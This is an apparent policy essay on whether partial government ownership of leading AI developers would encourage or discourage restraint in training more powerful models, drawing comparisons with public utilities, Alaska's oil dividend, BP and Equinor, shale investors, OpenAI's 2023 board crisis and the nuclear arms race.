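Nobody has yet observed how a government treats a leading AI developer that it partly owns. The US government's stake in Intel is passive, and stakes in OpenAI and other developers have only been proposed. Any claim about how such stakes would affect AI policy is therefore conjecture, although there is some relevant evidence from other industries.

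In 2016, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned power stations, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke clean air and drinking water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them for it. This supports the worry that governments are lenient toward what they own. But most of these facilities belonged to cities and other local bodies, which can't raise money as easily as private companies, and a regulator may see little point in fining taxpayers. A government with a minority stake in a rich company would be in a different situation.

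Alaska offers some evidence about how voters react to smaller payments from oil wealth. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the yearly payment from the state's oil fund to help balance the budget. Two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore full payments. Arguments about the payment have dominated the state's politics since.

Senator Sanders's proposed AI fund could create a similar attachment. If a strict limit on training reduced the value of the fund's shares by 10 percent, each American's yearly payment would fall by about $100, based on his office's estimates. Politicians would have to defend that loss to everyone who received a payment. But the shares might rise if a limit protected the leading companies from new competitors, much as oil quotas raised prices in Texas.

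The share donation that OpenAI discussed would create a weaker financial interest. If a 5 percent stake lost a tenth of its value, the public would take a one-time loss of about $6.2 billion at the company's latest valuation. That is a small sum for the federal government, and less than the tax it might collect from a successful AI industry over several years. A modest stake would add little to the financial reason the government already has to want AI companies to grow.

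### Whether private developers would hold back more

Supporters of public ownership can reply that private developers have a worse incentive, because they owe their investors a return and many have raised enormous sums on the promise of better models. A public owner could accept a lower profit, or none, for the sake of safety.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the best-known evidence that investors and staff can override a board that has legal control. The company's non-profit board had that control and no duty to make money for investors. When it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, investors pressed for his return and nearly all the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares, threatened to leave. He was back within five days. The board had complained about his honesty and wasn't trying to stop a training run, but a board that did try would presumably face the same pressure.

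In 2020 the oil company BP promised to cut its oil and gas production by 40 percent by 2030. It reduced the target to 25 percent in 2023 and dropped it in February 2025, after disappointing returns and pressure from investors. Equinor's plans are a problem for supporters of public ownership. The Norwegian state owns 67 percent of the company, which announced that same month that it would increase its oil and gas production by more than 10 percent in three years and halve its planned spending on renewable energy.

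Investors sometimes want less production. After years of losses from shale drilling, shareholders in American oil companies began demanding dividends instead of growth. When oil passed $100 a barrel in 2022, many listed companies were still cautious about drilling more. In a survey that March by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 59 percent of oil and gas executives said investor pressure was the main reason. AI investors could become just as cautious if large training runs stopped paying for themselves. But they would be protecting their money, so they might still fund a dangerous model, which can be very profitable.

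Private AI developers have also voluntarily held back. Anthropic at first kept its Mythos model from the public, but it remained free to train its next model and to sell access to selected customers in the meantime.

A public owner would not have investors to satisfy, but it would still face rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union owned all their nuclear weapons, yet by the mid-1980s they had more than 60,000 between them. If American officials thought China was about to overtake them in AI, they would probably want a state-owned developer to train its next model sooner.
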